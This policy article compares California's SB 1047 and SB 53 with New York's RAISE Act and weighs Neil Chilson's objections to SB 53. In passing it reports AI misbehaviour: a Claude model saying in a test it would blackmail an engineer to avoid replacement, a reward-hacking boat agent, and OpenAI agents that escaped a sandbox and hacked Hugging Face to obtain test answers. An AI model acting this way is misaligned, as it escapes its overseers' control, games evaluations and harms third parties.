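# Neil Chilson on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

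## What were SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and who is Neil Chilson?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the first US state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable general-purpose models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) on December 19, 2025, and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026. Much of the argument over the three bills is about whether a state should be able to forbid the release of a dangerous model, or should only make its developer publish a safety plan and follow it.

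Neil Chilson, a computer scientist and lawyer, opposed SB 53 but preferred it to SB 1047. He started out as a software developer at Alltel Information Systems and later practised telecommunications law, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*. He then joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, as an adviser to its acting chairman, Maureen Ohlhausen. He became the agency's acting chief technologist in July 2017, according to the FTC's *Neil Chilson*. He later held posts at Stand Together, a philanthropic network, and at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. He now heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, where he aims to create a policy and cultural environment in which emerging technologies can thrive, according to *About Neil* (2025), a biography from his testimony to the US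 House. He wrote about SB 53 in detail but does not appear to have published anything on the RAISE Act.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on that bill, also describes SB 1047. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took about 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent what the bill called "critical harm". Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable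 risk.

SB 1047 would have required an independent auditor to check the developer's work. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to set auditing standards and update the list of covered models. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought injunctions and punitive damages. Developers would have had to guess what a court would later consider reasonable.

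In his veto message, which the committee quotes at length, Newsom wrote that by covering only the most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not account for where a system was used, and so put strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

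He then commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their June 2025 report took "trust but verify" as its slogan and recommended public transparency about risks and safeguards, mandatory incident reports from developers, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation.

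### From the working group to SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and over the summer he and his colleagues reshaped it around the report. They also narrowed it in response to opposition. Amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower rules. Removing the audits was the biggest loss if one takes the "verify" in "trust but verify" seriously.

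The working group had cautioned against tests based on a developer's size because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can also build risky models. The bill nonetheless kept a computing threshold and added a revenue test, so it also did little to address Newsom's own complaint. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

Sources disagree by a day about when the legislature finished. The chronological bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 29 to 8 on September 13. LegiScan's list of roll calls includes the Senate vote twice, once under each date, which may explain the disagreement. September 13 is the better date because the bill history gives only that date for the Senate vote.

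The leaders of the working group endorsed SB 53, writing that it "moves us towards" the principles of their report. Their statement appeared in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In the same announcement, the office blamed the federal government for failing to enact AI policy and offered SB 53 as a model for the nation. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in the law firm DWT's client note *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

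### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's statute *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

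Nearly everything in the law refers to catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover bias, fraud by human users or job losses.

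A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. It covers, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, responds to them, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, and handles risks from models it uses only in-house. The statute sets no safety standard, so each company chooses its own thresholds, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own rules. A company may loosen its framework but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

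Frontier developers publish the transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report only has to give a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, supported languages and types of output, and intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card, the technical document many AI companies already issue with a model, can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions. Large frontier developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

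Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception is the only category that requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

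The whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop such a person from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act, and may not punish them for doing so. In court, the employee need only show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

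Fines run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. They apply to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones must publish and report but face no fine under it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill and told the committee it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for further changes, including a 60-day period to correct mistakes before any penalty.

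### The two versions of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a much tougher bill. Both houses approved it on June 12, 2025 (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such training, whatever their revenue. It also covered some models made by "knowledge distillation", which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs. Developers had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and give state officials a nearly complete copy on request.

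The RAISE bill's central clause, which had no counterpart in SB 53, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or through conduct by the model that would be a serious crime if a human did it. SB 1047 had contained a similar prohibition. Developers had 72 hours to report incidents, including near misses such as a theft of model weights that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk but had not yet harmed anyone. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

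The bill reached Hochul only in December. She first proposed replacing its whole text with SB 53's wording, almost verbatim, according to two people who had seen her edits and spoke to Lapowsky for *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...*, an article on the news site Transformer. She eventually signed the June bill on the agreement that the legislature would later change the law, a New York practice called a chapter amendment. Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) that she signed it a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer write in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026) that Hochul gave no public explanation for moving the bill towards SB 53, but her approval memorandum briefly gives one. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements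 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the June text. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and the clause on distillation. Its definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match California's, and its provisions on the framework and the transparency report are nearly identical to California's.

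The remaining differences all make New York's law more demanding for companies, except that it has no whistleblower rules. New York kept the 72-hour deadline, though it now applies to California's narrower list of incidents. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will run the system and can write further rules. SB 53 gives no agency such broad power to do so. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement that names their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

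| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the heaviest duties | 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | A frontier model and over $100 million in training compute | Same as SB 53 |
| Bar on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mandatory outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
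| New whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Preemption and the moratorium

Congress could override all of these rules through federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or courts can infer preemption when federal regulation is so pervasive that it fills a whole field, as Bullock explains in *AI Federalism* (2025). SB 53 yields to federal law wherever federal law preempts it, and it overrides city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers adopted since the start of 2025. Both states can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict.

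In May 2025, while the California and New York legislatures were still considering SB 53 and RAISE, the US House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing almost any AI-specific law for ten years. Backers of the moratorium later shortened it to five years, exempted generally applicable laws and tied it to federal broadband money. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

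## Why did Chilson prefer SB 53 to SB 1047 but still oppose it?

Chilson preferred SB 53 to SB 1047 because SB 53 did not tell companies how to develop their models. He still opposed it because he thought the danger was small and the law would do little about it. He gave this opinion in *More on SB 53*, a post in his newsletter, Out of Control. He wrote the post two months after the US Senate threw out the moratorium, between SB 53's amendments on September 5, 2025, and the final vote in California on September 13.

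### The comparison with SB 1047

Chilson wrote that both bills would make companies explain publicly how they handle certain risks. SB 1047 would also have regulated how companies developed their models, through rules he called "vague and impossible to comply with". He considered SB 53 "less onerous and problematic" because it had no such rules.

He did not say which rules he meant, but they were probably the duty to take reasonable measures against critical harm and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. "Vague" is a fair description of both, since no court had decided what precautions were reasonable for a frontier model.

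The word "impossible" is harder to defend. *Guide to SB 1047*, from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, explains that each developer would have written its own safety plan, with objective criteria for judging compliance. The plan's quality and the developer's adherence to it would have helped determine whether the developer had used reasonable care, the ordinary standard in American negligence law. Hospitals and carmakers meet that standard without a list of exact steps. The shutdown rule covered only copies under the developer's control, so a company that had let the public download a model would not have had to shut down the downloaded copies.

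Chilson also made SB 53 sound a little milder than it is. He summarized it as requiring companies to "publish and maintain" a frontier AI framework, but they must also follow the framework or risk a fine, which is a rule about conduct. His preference for SB 53 over SB 1047 still makes sense, because a company can check whether it followed its own plan much more easily than it can predict what a court will find reasonable.

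Much of the industry also seems to have preferred SB 53 to SB 1047. The Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described SB 53 as "watered-down" and reported that technology companies were still pushing back, but more quietly than the year before.

### Costs and benefits

Chilson thinks that "the risks are small", that SB 53's requirements "won't reduce them much in any case", and that the bill's costs exceed its benefits for companies of all sizes. He gives this overall judgment in one sentence, in a passage about small companies, and provides no figures for the costs or benefits.

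He asked legislators to amend the bill, not to vote it down. The post ends with a request for "narrow fixes that preserve its transparency goals", most of them about modified models, whistleblowers and the revenue threshold. He also wanted the definition of catastrophic risk changed. He had criticised it in his previous post, and in this one he wrote only that it "falls short" and that the legislature should fix a "fundamental mischaracterization of risk".

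Legislators had been changing that definition all summer. In July it required more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September the bill used the lower casualty threshold that became law, and it excluded risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, harm the model did not materially contribute to, and losses in share value.

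Whether the law is worth its cost depends heavily on numbers that nobody has. Suppose compliance costs all the covered companies together $10 million a year. The law would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by one percentage point, say from 3% to 2%. But if the chance was only 0.1%, even a law that removed the risk completely would save an average of $1 million a year, a tenth of its cost. (Preventing deaths and injuries would add to the benefit.) So if Chilson's low estimate of the risk is right, that alone could mean the law isn't worth its cost.

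Anthropic had a different view of the costs. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports its argument that without such a law, companies might have an incentive to put growth ahead of safety. If the bill only formalised existing practice, as Anthropic had told the committee, compliance would cost little for companies already doing the work, but the law would also change little at first. Its main benefit would be to guard against a company dropping its safeguards under competitive pressure, a possibility that Chilson's post does not discuss. Anthropic was not neutral, because the law would hold its rivals to practices it had already adopted.

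Other companies worried more about what would come after SB 53. Albergotti reports that OpenAI warned legislators they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, California's 1970 environmental review law, began as a seemingly simple requirement and led to years of lawsuits over new buildings.

### Why Chilson thinks the risks are small

Chilson gave no reasons for thinking so in the SB 53 post, but he gave some a few months later in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), his review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI research will produce machines far more intelligent than people, that nobody will be able to fully specify the machines' goals, and that everyone will die as a result. They want governments to stop AI research, by force if necessary.

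Chilson first objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as predicting and steering the world. He argues that these are separate abilities. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a commute but cannot drive the car. Steering requires feedback, memory, a means of acting and lasting goals. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good prediction sometimes requires action, such as running an experiment. Chilson answers that this shows only that a system unable to act will predict less well. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate, but it still would not control the weather.

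He then applies the distinction to current AI. He writes that large language models predict the next element in a sequence and do not pursue goals. Companies build agents out of these models, but he says the parts that set goals, plan and act are "crafted, not grown", using traditional techniques that people can interpret.

His other argument is that more intelligence would not give a superintelligent AI total control, because it would have to act among complex systems such as markets and societies. These systems also predict and steer, and they have mostly made people better off even though nobody fully understands or controls them. They would resist the AI's actions, and some of their behaviour is impossible to predict efficiently with any amount of computing power.

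The argument about agents is the weakest part of the review. In current agents, the language model itself usually plans the work, which includes choosing the next step, writing the code and deciding what to try when something fails. Training can also produce goal-seeking that nobody designed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives an old example in its September 2025 analysis of SB 53. A system trained by trial and error to play a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles and crash into other boats because this scored more points than winning the race.

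The argument about complex systems is better, but it is about whether an AI could take over civilisation. SB 53's threshold is much lower, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. An attack on a hospital network could do that much harm without the attacker controlling anything larger than the network. Chilson also accepts in the review that cybersecurity and misuse are "real risks" and calls for "thoughtful governance" of them. SB 53 covers severe cases of those risks. The review therefore supports a low estimate of the chance of extinction, but it gives much weaker support to his claim that the risks SB 53 covers are small.

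### The case for disclosure

The committee's defence of SB 53 does not depend on the risk being large. The committee calls the bill "very light-touch" and borrows the "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report*: governments that act early, on thin evidence, may write useless rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late. A disclosure law is a way to collect evidence in the meantime.

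The evidence the committee had in 2025 was suggestive at best. In a classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots helped students identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and described how to make them, but this did not show that the students could have made any of them. In a test by Anthropic, its Claude 4 model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about the danger from deceptive or rogue AI, partly because the evidence was sparse. Chilson could reasonably have concluded from the same experiments that the risk was small, but he would still have needed a reason not to want better evidence.

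*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, also treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. (Cuéllar, a co-author, helped lead the working group whose recommendations the bill followed.) On this view, SB 53 should be judged by whether officials learn things from it that they would not otherwise know. Chilson leaves out that benefit when he says the law "won't reduce" the risks much.

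Some people who take the risks far more seriously than Chilson agree with him that disclosure will not do much. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* points out that SB 53 lets a company release a model that has failed the company's own safety evaluations. (The release would violate the company's framework if the framework ruled it out, but the law does not require the framework to do so.) The paper also compares disclosure to the financial reporting that did not prevent the 2008 crash. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls "mere transparency" insufficient in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Both sources favor stronger law on the grounds that the danger is serious enough to justify it, and Chilson can use their criticism of SB 53 only by setting that belief aside.

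### Salib's question

In June 2025, the legal scholar Peter Salib asked why people who believe that AI could cause mass deaths keep opposing the bills meant to prevent them. Salib (2025) discussed SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, and named Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein as examples of such opponents. He did not mention Chilson.

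Salib grants that many of the critics' complaints are correct. Terms like "unreasonable" are ambiguous, state enforcers are short of resources, and compliance is harder for small companies. But he thinks one could say the same of almost any law, and that someone who accepts the danger should reject a decent bill only if they can describe a better one and have reason to think Congress will offer it. He adds that a broad standard can be an advantage when nobody yet knows the best precautions, which is also a reply to Chilson's complaint that SB 1047 was vague.

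Chilson is not being inconsistent, because he does not share Salib's starting belief. If the risks are small, it makes sense to oppose a law against them. He also passes part of Salib's test, since he proposed specific changes to SB 53. But Salib's question still applies to him on cybersecurity and misuse, which he counts as real risks. He wants thoughtful governance of those risks but thinks the burdens of a transparency law outweigh its benefits. He should therefore say what kind of governance would justify its burdens, but neither the post nor the review does so.

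### The Hugging Face break-in and the law in 2026

Both pieces came out before the best test of his view so far. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In its later complaint, California put the number of agents at about 700 and the length of the attack at about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

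The break-in is strong evidence against Chilson's account of agents. OpenAI had not told its agents to attack another company, and they got past controls its engineers had built to contain them. The break-in is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because Hugging Face's account includes no deaths and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The small scale of the harm fits Chilson's argument that the outside world constrains such systems, but the agents' narrow aim would explain it just as well.

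SB 53 had been in force for more than six months by then. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not prevent the attack and that the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The attack probably fell short because a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. The committee's list of changes made to satisfy opponents includes limiting certain categories of incident to those that result in actual harm.

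Chilson was right that SB 53 would do little, at least in this case, but the case does not support his conclusion that California needed less law. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower bill had been a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This does not prove that a stronger law would work, since a large company can afford rules that would hurt its smaller rivals. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 1047 had included outside audits and a shutdown requirement, so California is now reconsidering some of the requirements Chilson was glad to see it drop.

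On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Xinhua lists claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public-nuisance law, but none under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. He also alleges that the company publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents in testing, then admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

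These are allegations, and the suit does not establish how likely a catastrophe is. It shows that California can sue an AI company under general law, which supports the case against special AI statutes. But Bonta acted after the attack, and most of the incidents he describes were not public. If the figures of 80 and 27 are right, they support a broader reporting duty than SB 53's.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well SB 53's own reporting system works, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature anonymised yearly summaries of these reports, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

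## Which parts of SB 53 did Chilson want changed, and was he right about them?

Chilson wanted changes to SB 53's rules on modified models, whistleblowers and company size, and California made none of them. His best objection was to the $500 million revenue threshold, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. His fix for modified models would have easily removed a doubt. He was least convincing on whistleblowers, where he blamed SB 53 for a court procedure that California had applied to employers in every industry since 2018.

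### Models that someone else has modified

SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". In *More on SB 53*, Chilson asked whose modifications count. The rule is clear if developers change their own models. But he thought that if an unrelated company modified a model, the original developer might have to update its report or pay a fine, even if it didn't know about the change.

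This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Someone can retrain such a model on new data and post the result anonymously. The original developer often can't find out who did it or what they changed.

Chilson proposed adding one sentence to the bill, stating that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting duties for the original developer. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for much the same thing in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text has no such sentence. (AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces it in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).)

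The law probably works without this change. A developer must publish the report before or while "deploying" the model, which means making it available to a third party. A developer that released only the original version has not deployed a copy that someone else modified, and it could not publish a report in time for a release it didn't know about. Large frontier developers must also explain in their frameworks how they decide when their models have changed enough to need a new report, so they could specify that only their own changes count.

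The question is harder when a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's own platform, because the developer makes the modified version available but the customer chose the changes. Chilson's proposed sentence would have settled that question.

It would not have settled a similar problem with incident reports. Developers must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of" their frontier models, and a copy of an open-weight model that a stranger has altered might still count as one of them. The 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer does not break the rule by failing to report an incident it doesn't know about. *SB 53 FAQs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an earlier draft, gives open-source developers the same assurance about misuse they could not have known about. But a developer that read in the news about a death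 involving an altered copy would still have to guess whether to report it.

### The "layoff shield"

Under SB 53, a covered employee who claims retaliation can ask a court for an injunction, which could put them back in their job while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is "reasonable cause" to believe the company broke the retaliation rule. The order stays in force even if the company appeals.

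Chilson, who noted that he is not a labor lawyer, called this a "de facto layoff shield". He argued that an employee about to lose their job could file a claim and freeze the decision for months "with hardly any evidence". He thought the bill's vague terms, such as "loss of control", would make the standard easy to meet, and that companies would feel heavy pressure to settle weak claims.

Chilson wanted employees to show some initial evidence that the company had retaliated against them for their report. He would have let courts restore a job or pay but not direct the company's operations. To discourage bad-faith claims, he suggested a bond or a rule that could make an unsuccessful employee pay the company's legal fees. He also wanted a faster appeal against the injunction while the main case continued.

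California already had almost the same procedure. SB 53 copies most of the procedure's wording from section 1102.62 of the state's Labor Code, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* (2025), including the "reasonable cause" standard and the rule on appeals. Employees who report suspected violations of any law have been able to use that section since January 1, 2018, the effective date given in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.61* (2022).

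When California changed its retaliation law, the law firm Goodwin made the same complaint as Chilson, warning in *California Retaliation Law Altered to Favor Employees* (2017) that employers could have to take a worker back for the many months a retaliation case can last. Before the change, a worker seeking an injunction had to show that they would suffer irreparable harm without it. The easier standard had been in force for more than seven years when Chilson wrote, and he gave no example of anyone using it to avoid a layoff.

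The employee also needs more than a vague worry about safety. The court must have reasonable cause to believe that the company punished the employee for making a protected report, which is close to the link Chilson wanted to add. The injunction also cannot stop a company from dismissing someone "for conduct that is unrelated to the claim of the retaliation", an exception Chilson did not mention. This exception clearly covers misconduct, but it may not cover a mass layoff, which has nothing to do with any one employee's conduct, so Chilson may be right about layoffs.

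Chilson is right that employees do not need a strong case to get protection. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2025) describes a California employee who lost his job after telling his employer that it was breaking the state's equal-pay law. A jury found in his favor, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because the employee had misread the law. The appeal court reversed the judge's decision because the jury had enough evidence that the employee had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a violation. An AI researcher who was wrong about a catastrophic risk could also be protected. But few people would dare to report a risk if the law protected only correct reports.

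Existing whistleblower law, which the trade groups thought was enough, mainly protects people who report violations of law. The governor's working group had pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting covered employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened. This is the main new legal exposure for employers, and it is much smaller than Chilson's description suggests.

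The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, thinks the whistleblower protection is too narrow. Its *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. The term could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. The law doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators. It also doesn't protect someone who warns of a danger that could kill 40 people, unless the company has also broken a law. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, although an employee can also sue for damages.

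Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, argue that the law should make companies report specific dangers instead of relying on employees to risk their careers. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, surveyed employees of frontier AI companies, and all who responded had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. This suggests that sincere whistleblowers may stay quiet. It is weaker evidence about opportunists, who would want the injunction and would not care how the government responded.

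Some of Chilson's fixes, such as faster appeals and a limit on what courts can order, would put little burden on honest employees. The bond would burden them more, because they would have to put up money when they may have just lost their salary.

### Anonymous reports as evidence in lawsuits

At least once a quarter, large frontier developers must give their officers and directors the reports from their anonymous internal channel and the company's responses. Chilson called the channel a "discovery goldmine". Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. After an accident, for example, shareholders could use the quarterly records to argue that the directors knew about the danger and did nothing. Chilson expected companies to respond with defensive paperwork that would not make anyone safer.

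He wanted attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, to protect the reports and the summaries that go to directors. Regulators could still see the summaries, but other litigants could not. He also wanted the reports to go to the board's audit or ethics committee, which would forward only the important ones.

LawAI disagrees with Chilson about the quarterly updates and considers them the channel's most important feature, because they show the board what employees are worried about. The records could also help directors in court if they had responded sensibly to a warning. Chilson is probably right that people write more cautiously when they expect lawyers to read the result, but neither he nor LawAI offers evidence about which effect is larger.

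Chilson's privilege proposal would create a new protection, though he described it as "preserving" existing ones. Privilege normally covers requests for legal advice, and an engineer's warning that a model is dangerous is usually not one. The proposal would make it harder for people hurt in an accident to learn whether the company had ignored a warning. Sending reports to a committee is more reasonable because it would spare the full board from trivial complaints, though a few directors would then decide which complaints were trivial.

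### The $500 million threshold

Chilson objected that the revenue threshold counts all of a company's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI, and exempts smaller companies that build equally powerful models.

To support the first complaint, he cited a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. He wrote that SB 53 could "potentially" apply to thousands of companies. But a company must also have trained, or started training, a frontier model. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, according to LawAI. Chilson conceded that even without SB 53, companies outside the AI industry would almost certainly license models rather than build them, because building one is so expensive. He still argued that the law discourages them "on the margin" from building their own. That effect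 must be tiny, since a retailer that could afford to train a frontier model could also afford to write a safety framework.

He also warned of cliff effects, in which companies stay small to avoid a rule that starts at a certain size, citing France, where extra rules apply to firms with 50 employees. The comparison is weak. New rules can be a serious cost for a firm of 50 people, but a developer whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would gain $2 million in sales, and the largest fine for a single violation is $1 million. The developer would have little reason to turn away customers to avoid writing a framework. It is more plausible that a large company could pay an independent startup to train a model for it. SB 53 combines the revenue of companies under common control, but it would not count the customer's revenue as the startup's.

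The second complaint is much better. Chilson argued that if the legislature is worried about what models can do, a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The governor's working group had warned against tests based on company size for the same reason. It had also made Chilson's first point, that such tests could cover large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

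In January 2026, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI was, by LawAI's count, publicly known to have trained a frontier model but was not a *large* frontier developer, so it did not have to publish a safety framework.

Chilson accepted that there was a practical case for the exemption. Compliance is expensive, and requiring it of small companies could protect the biggest developers from competition. Anthropic gave the legislature another reason, that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That is true, but it does not justify a revenue test, because the computing threshold already excludes companies with less powerful models. A revenue test does have the advantage that a company knows its previous year's revenue before it starts training.

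New York's legislature had already passed a fix for the threshold when Chilson wrote that there "may not be an easy fix." The original RAISE Act used a company's spending on training compute, which is closer to what makes a model powerful and also shows that the company has money.

### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model?

Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue downloads an open-weight model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, then fine-tunes it on its own data using another 10^23. Chilson wrote that such a company has no duties under SB 53. A commenter on his post disagreed, quoting a clause that counts computing "for the original training run" as well as for later fine-tuning.

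The clause is part of the definition of a frontier model. If the original run counts, the total is 2.001 × 10^26 operations, and the fine-tuned model is a frontier model. The company has more than $500 million in revenue, so on this reading it is a large frontier developer, with all the duties that follow.

Chilson relied on the separate definition of a frontier developer. To meet it, a company must have trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. The company in the example used only a thousandth of that amount.

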